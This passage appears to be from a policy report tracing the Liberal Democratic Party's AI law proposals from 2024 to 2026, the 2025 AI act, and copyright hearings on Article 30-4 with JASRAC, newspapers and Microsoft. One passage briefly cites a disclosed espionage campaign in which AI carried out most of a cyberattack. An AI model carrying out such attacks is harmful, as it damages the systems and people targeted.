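Three of the five people who wrote the draft had direct access to the government through its AI panels. They appear in the attendance list of the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of a joint meeting of two panels on 26 December 2024. Okada sat on the AI Strategy Council, while Ikegai and Tonomura belonged to a newer group studying whether Japan needed an AI law. Matsuo chaired both panels.

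The act that parliament passed five months later was much milder than the draft. It kept the general aim of promoting AI while dealing with its risks, but dropped the designation of powerful developers, the seven duties and the penalties. One possible reason is that Japan no longer had an American example to follow, since President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025.

The LDP nevertheless treats the act as its own achievement. The party's AI and web3 subcommittee took over the project team's work, and its "AI White Paper 2.0", dated 19 May 2026, calls the 2024 draft the foundation of the act. That fairly describes how the party's campaign for a law began, but it overstates how much of the draft made it into the act, as the subcommittee's own requests show.

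| | Draft, February 2024 | Act, May 2025 | Subcommittee's requests, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Seven safety measures for designated developers | Businesses must cooperate with government measures | Keep the act's framework and update it continually |
| Reporting | Regular reports on safety arrangements | No regular reports; the government can investigate and request information | Keep studying reports from suppliers of AI that is important as infrastructure |
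| Enforcement | Inspections, corrections, fines and criminal penalties | Guidance and advice, without penalties | Consider penalties for companies that ignore requests under article 16 |

Article 16 covers investigations, guidance and requests for information. The subcommittee argues for strengthening it because the United States, Europe and China have wider powers to demand information, and Japan must not be less well informed in an emergency. This argument is close to the draft's second scenario. The draft's proposed reporting rule would have applied to developers based on the size and purpose of their models. The subcommittee would instead consider how much society depends on a system, and would include companies that supply AI without developing it.

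The subcommittee still wants to rely heavily on guidelines, but it is less cautious than it was in 2024. It argues that Japan can no longer wait for a serious accident before starting to draft legislation. Cyberattacks are one reason. The paper cites an espionage campaign that the American company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI carried out most of the attack. It also cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's ability to find software flaws.

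The subcommittee is still concerned about the AI Safety Institute. It wants the institute to match Britain's in the number and quality of its staff, with salaries high enough to attract good engineers. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, spoke on 26 November 2025, and on 17 December the subcommittee discussed a draft emergency proposal on strengthening the institute. This schedule makes it plausible that her testimony contributed to the proposal.

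The party has moved further from the idea that Japan mainly needs its own version of ChatGPT. The subcommittee wants "AI sovereignty", meaning enough control over chips, data, computing and models that no single country or company can cut Japan off. It rejects making everything in Japan. Its priorities are AI for particular industries and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The team had already singled out robots, cars and materials in 2024, but the funding is now much larger. The subcommittee points to a 2026 budget of 387.3 billion yen for a project to develop a foundation model for physical AI.

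The new paper opens with a quotation from a hearing, as the party's summary of the 2023 paper did. The quotation is from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind whom the subcommittee credits with introducing the term AGI. He spoke on 17 March 2026 about the arrival of AGI and Japan's prospects. In the subcommittee's Japanese text, he described the present as only the prologue to an enormous transformation of human society. Like the three quotations of 2023, the remark does not support any particular recommendation.

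The schedule annexed to the 2026 paper names far more individual speakers than the one for 2023, but it also omits the questions and answers. Matsuo testified again in February 2026, and Ren Ito, who had represented Stability AI in March 2023, returned in March 2026 for the Japanese company Sakana AI. Okada, Ikegai and Tonomura were in the working group for the 2026 paper.

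## Where rights-holder groups were heard on copyright

Neither of the project team's schedules lists a rights-holder group (a body that represents authors, performers, publishers or other copyright owners) among the 2023 speakers. The closest was the software association BSA, whose members own valuable copyrights, but many of them also develop AI. Adobe and Microsoft Japan, which also appeared, are in a similar position.

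Groups whose members' work goes into training data testified to the government in 2023, but they do not appear in the schedules of the LDP team's meetings. Google and Nvidia each had a session to themselves. The team may still have had contact with creators, since the schedules omit the experts it consulted outside its meetings.

### The dispute over Article 30-4

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, which dates from a 2018 amendment, lets anyone use a work without permission if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. A slide deck by Taro Yamada, an LDP member of the upper house, reproduces the text. One permitted purpose is data analysis, defined as extracting information about the language, sounds, images or other elements of many works and comparing or classifying it. Training an AI model generally counts as data analysis. A proviso excludes uses that would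 unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work and how it is used.

Japan's rule is broader than the EU's. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, it covers commercial use, gives owners no right to opt out, and does not require the developer to have lawful access to the work.

Copyright owners can still object to a model's output, but they have to show that it is similar to their work and that it was based on that work, a condition known as dependence. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, therefore treats training and output as separate stages. Training is generally permitted, and ordinary copyright rules apply to the output.

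JASRAC, which collects royalties for Japanese songwriters and music publishers, rejected this division. It cited three harms identified by CISAC, the international confederation of royalty-collecting societies. Companies could profit from works without paying for them, AI could produce competing works much faster and more cheaply than people, and some outputs could infringe copyright. The two-stage approach deals only with the third harm. JASRAC put most weight on the second. Its songwriters considered it unfair to compete with a machine trained on their own work.

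Developers replied that models need a lot of data. Microsoft Japan argued that a model trained on a limited selection would give less accurate and more biased answers. It also pointed out that copyright protects particular expressions but not style, so other painters could adopt Monet's Impressionism. The Japan Association of New Economy (2024), a business group, wanted Japan to make the fullest use of Article 30-4. It described a cycle in which creators keep producing good work and developers keep training on it. Creators' groups doubted that creators could still earn a living, which the cycle requires.

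### The party's intellectual property commission

The LDP has a separate research commission on intellectual property, which would have been a more natural place for creators to testify. Takashi Yamashita chaired its digital content subcommittee, and Yamada ran the secretariat. According to Yamada's slides, the subcommittee was supposed to win broad agreement from creators, other rights holders and users for a copyright bill in 2023, and to sort out legal questions about new technologies, including AI.

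The LDP commission's proposal of 23 May 2023 comes with a list of hearings. The subcommittee took up AI and copyright at three sessions within a week:

- On 5 April, the Cabinet Office and the Agency for Cultural Affairs explained AI policy so far.
- On 7 April, Tatsuhiro Ueno, a copyright scholar at Waseda University, spoke on AI and intellectual property.
- On 11 April, Microsoft Japan spoke on the same subject.

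No rights-holder group appeared at any of the 2023 AI hearings. The subcommittee had heard from the head of the Content Overseas Distribution Association, an anti-piracy body, in December 2022, but the subject was pirate websites.

The list also shows no joint meeting with the project team, although the commission met jointly with other party bodies to examine two bills. The main link between the two groups was Taira, who chaired both the commission's data subcommittee and the project team. Kazuto Ataka spoke to that subcommittee on 10 January 2023, five weeks before he spoke to the project team. The subcommittee's recommendations on archives and Japanese training data also closely resemble the team's.

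The commission's list of sessions is incomplete. It shows none on 17 May, but Yamada's slides credit some diagrams to papers that two ministries submitted to the digital content subcommittee that day. Rights holders could have spoken at another unlisted session, but it would be odd for the party to leave them out of a proposal that dealt at length with creators' interests.

In the proposal, the commission asked the government to collect actual cases, work out the legal position, and consider soft law along with cultural and competition policy. It named the treatment of Article 30-4 as one of the open questions. The party had therefore not yet committed to keeping the rule unchanged, but it did not ask for an amendment either. In a separate passage that did not mention AI training, the commission called for new ways to pay creators as streaming and other online platforms changed the market.

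### What JASRAC asked for

That autumn a government panel on intellectual property in the AI era invited both sides to speak. Its published minutes attribute each question and answer to a named person.

JASRAC appeared at the second meeting, on 18 October 2023. According to the minutes, it had held a symposium on AI in March and published a position statement in July. It made four requests:

1. Give rights holders a choice over whether developers may train on their works.
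2. Require developers to record and disclose which works they used.
3. Make dependence easier to prove, for example by presuming that an output is based on any work in the training data unless the AI company shows otherwise.
4. Punish people who falsely claim to be the author of AI output that is not a copyrighted work.

Disclosure and the presumption were meant to work together. Without disclosure, a songwriter can't find out whether a song was in the training data. Even with disclosure, the songwriter would need the presumption to avoid having to prove that the output was based on that song.

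JASRAC did not think technical measures or private contracts would be enough. Songwriters often do not control how recordings of their songs are distributed, so they cannot make distributors block the crawlers that collect training data. Many do not own the recordings either, which leaves them with little to sell to an AI developer.

The panel mostly asked how far these demands went. Okumura, a copyright scholar, asked whether JASRAC objected to training even if the output resembled no existing work. JASRAC said that rights holders wanted a choice even then. Sadoshima, who runs an agency for creators, worried about tracing an AI song back to its influences to share out the money. He feared that the same method could then be applied to human musicians, who also learn from others. JASRAC replied that it had in mind ordinary licences based on actual use.

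Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer, asked how many creators already depended on AI tools, since limits on training might hurt them too. JASRAC had not surveyed all its creators, but knew that many younger ones used such tools. Because retraining a model is very expensive, a member from the AI company ABEJA asked whether a copyright owner who had agreed to training could later withdraw. JASRAC did not fully answer, but said it expected to license each round of training according to what the developer used.

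Okada, the lawyer from the project team's working group, also sat on this panel. He asked whether any country's copyright law came close to what JASRAC wanted, and whether any voluntary payment scheme had succeeded in music. JASRAC knew of no example of either, though European societies were working on licences linked to the right to opt out. Okada is the best-documented way this testimony could have reached the project team, but there is no record that he passed it on.

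The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which represents companies' intellectual property staff, spoke at the same meeting. It preferred guidelines and technical solutions to new laws because laws could be out of date by the time they took effect. It also wanted to protect trade secrets, including a company's choice of training data. This conflicts with JASRAC's demand for disclosure. The association was more open to payment when developers fine-tune a model on specific material. Outputs are then more likely to resemble the originals, so developers would have a clearer reason to buy a licence.

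### Microsoft and the newspapers

Microsoft Japan and the newspaper publishers' association both testified at the third meeting, on 7 November, so its minutes come closest to a debate between the two sides. Microsoft supported Article 30-4 and asked the government not to interpret it in a way that would discourage companies from relying on it. It said copyright owners who objected to training could use a machine-readable signal such as robots.txt, a file on a website that asks crawlers to stay away, and it saw no need for a law to back this up.

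The company suggested that creators could earn money by making better work with AI or by selling attractive training datasets. Living artists could ask it to restrict images linked to their names in its image generator. It also promised to defend business customers sued over the output of its Copilot products.

Fukui took up Microsoft's example of Monet, asking whether he could have gone on painting if someone had used AI to make 10,000 paintings in his style overnight, just as his own were starting to sell. Microsoft had no quantitative assessment of such effects. It also could not tell Fukui how widely developers respected robots.txt, because OpenAI had trained the models behind its services. This was a weak point in its case against legislation, since robots.txt is voluntary and protects owners only if developers obey it. The Japan Association of New Economy later wrote that many developers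 do.

The newspaper association wanted Article 30-4 amended and, until that was possible, asked the government to clarify the proviso quickly. It also wanted a system that would let owners refuse training or require permission for it, and that would legally require developers to comply. The association argued that training on news already fell under the proviso, because newspapers sell article databases and collections of text for data analysis, and free copying undercuts those sales. It said robots.txt was not enough because it could not protect articles that other websites had quoted.

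The association's evidence was less convincing than its economic argument. The association showed an answer from Microsoft's Bing that matched much of a Yomiuri Shimbun article, and one from Google that seemed to draw on the subscriber-only part of a Mainichi Shimbun article. Fukui pointed out that Bing had probably searched the web, found the Yomiuri article and summarised it. Article 47-5 covers this use, which is separate from training. It allows only minor use of a work in services such as search. The association agreed but still considered free training a separate problem. Fukui warned that the discussion would make no progress without examples of abuse under Article 30-4 itself. Another member then tried some of the same questions and got quite different answers, which made it harder to establish what the AI had copied.

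Okumura asked whether the newspapers also wanted protection for facts and for the work of reporting, neither of which copyright covers. A representative from the Asahi Shimbun said they did, if possible. The representative accepted that copyright law could not solve the whole problem and suggested rules that would also apply to foreign AI companies, as the EU's privacy law does. Ueno, who had briefed the LDP's commission in April and was now on the panel, doubted that amending the Copyright Act would resolve the concerns he had heard.

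### How far the party met these requests

The 2023 white paper could not have responded to this testimony, which came six months later. In the paper, the project team suggested guidelines to promote AI, prevent abuse and help the content industry. The commission's May proposal has the same three aims, so one text probably drew on the other or they had a common source. The team had settled nearly all of the white paper's text by the end of March, so the wording probably did not come from the commission's April hearings on AI.

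The government had settled its position on AI and copyright by the time the team wrote its 2024 white paper. On 15 March 2024 a subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs released guidance on the subject, which AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* describes as a response to the concerns of the news media. Ueno also served on that subcommittee and helped write the guidance. Ueno's *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024) explains the guidance and acknowledges that it will need revision as technology changes.

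The guidance left Article 30-4 unchanged but explained its limits. Teaching material from AXIES, a Japanese university IT association, gives two examples: developers cannot rely on the article for additional training meant to generate works similar to the training data, or if they use without permission a database sold for AI training. The second example helps newspapers that sell such databases, but it falls well short of a general right to refuse. The guidance also moved closer to JASRAC's position on proof, since it would normally presume that an output depended on a work if that work was in the training data.

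Business groups welcomed the draft. The Japan Association of New Economy called it extremely useful, while the electronics industry association JEITA asked for several points to be clarified.

The project team put copyright at the end of the safety chapter in the LDP's 2024 white paper. The team welcomed the decision to keep the existing law and called for publicity and dialogue. Copyright had been an open question for the party's commission in May 2023, but by 2024 it was more or less settled.

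| Request | Made by | Outcome by April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amend Article 30-4 | Newspapers | No; the party welcomed keeping the law |
| A legal right to refuse training | JASRAC and newspapers | No; the party favoured dialogue |
| Clarify the proviso | Newspapers | Mostly yes, through the guidance |
| Disclosure of training data by law | JASRAC | No |
| Easier proof of dependence | JASRAC | Partly, through the guidance |
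| Penalties for false authorship | JASRAC | No new penalty |

The groups therefore got some clarification, which developers had also wanted, but almost none of the new legal rights they asked for. The guidance does not bind the courts, and the intellectual property panel's interim report of May 2024 has no legal force, according to its cover page. In December 2024, the performers' rights centre CPRA was still urging the government to consider what protection performers needed as the use of AI spread (*「知的財産推進計画 2025」の策定に向けた意見*, 2024).

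In 2026, Article 30-4 still has no opt-out, and the proviso is still the main limit on it. There is now a code of principles on intellectual property and transparency for generative AI, but Chambers describes it as non-binding, so it does not create the legal duty of disclosure that JASRAC wanted. In its May 2026 paper, the LDP subcommittee generally preferred guidelines. That preference fits a voluntary code better than a new right to refuse training, though it does not rule out a change to the Copyright Act.
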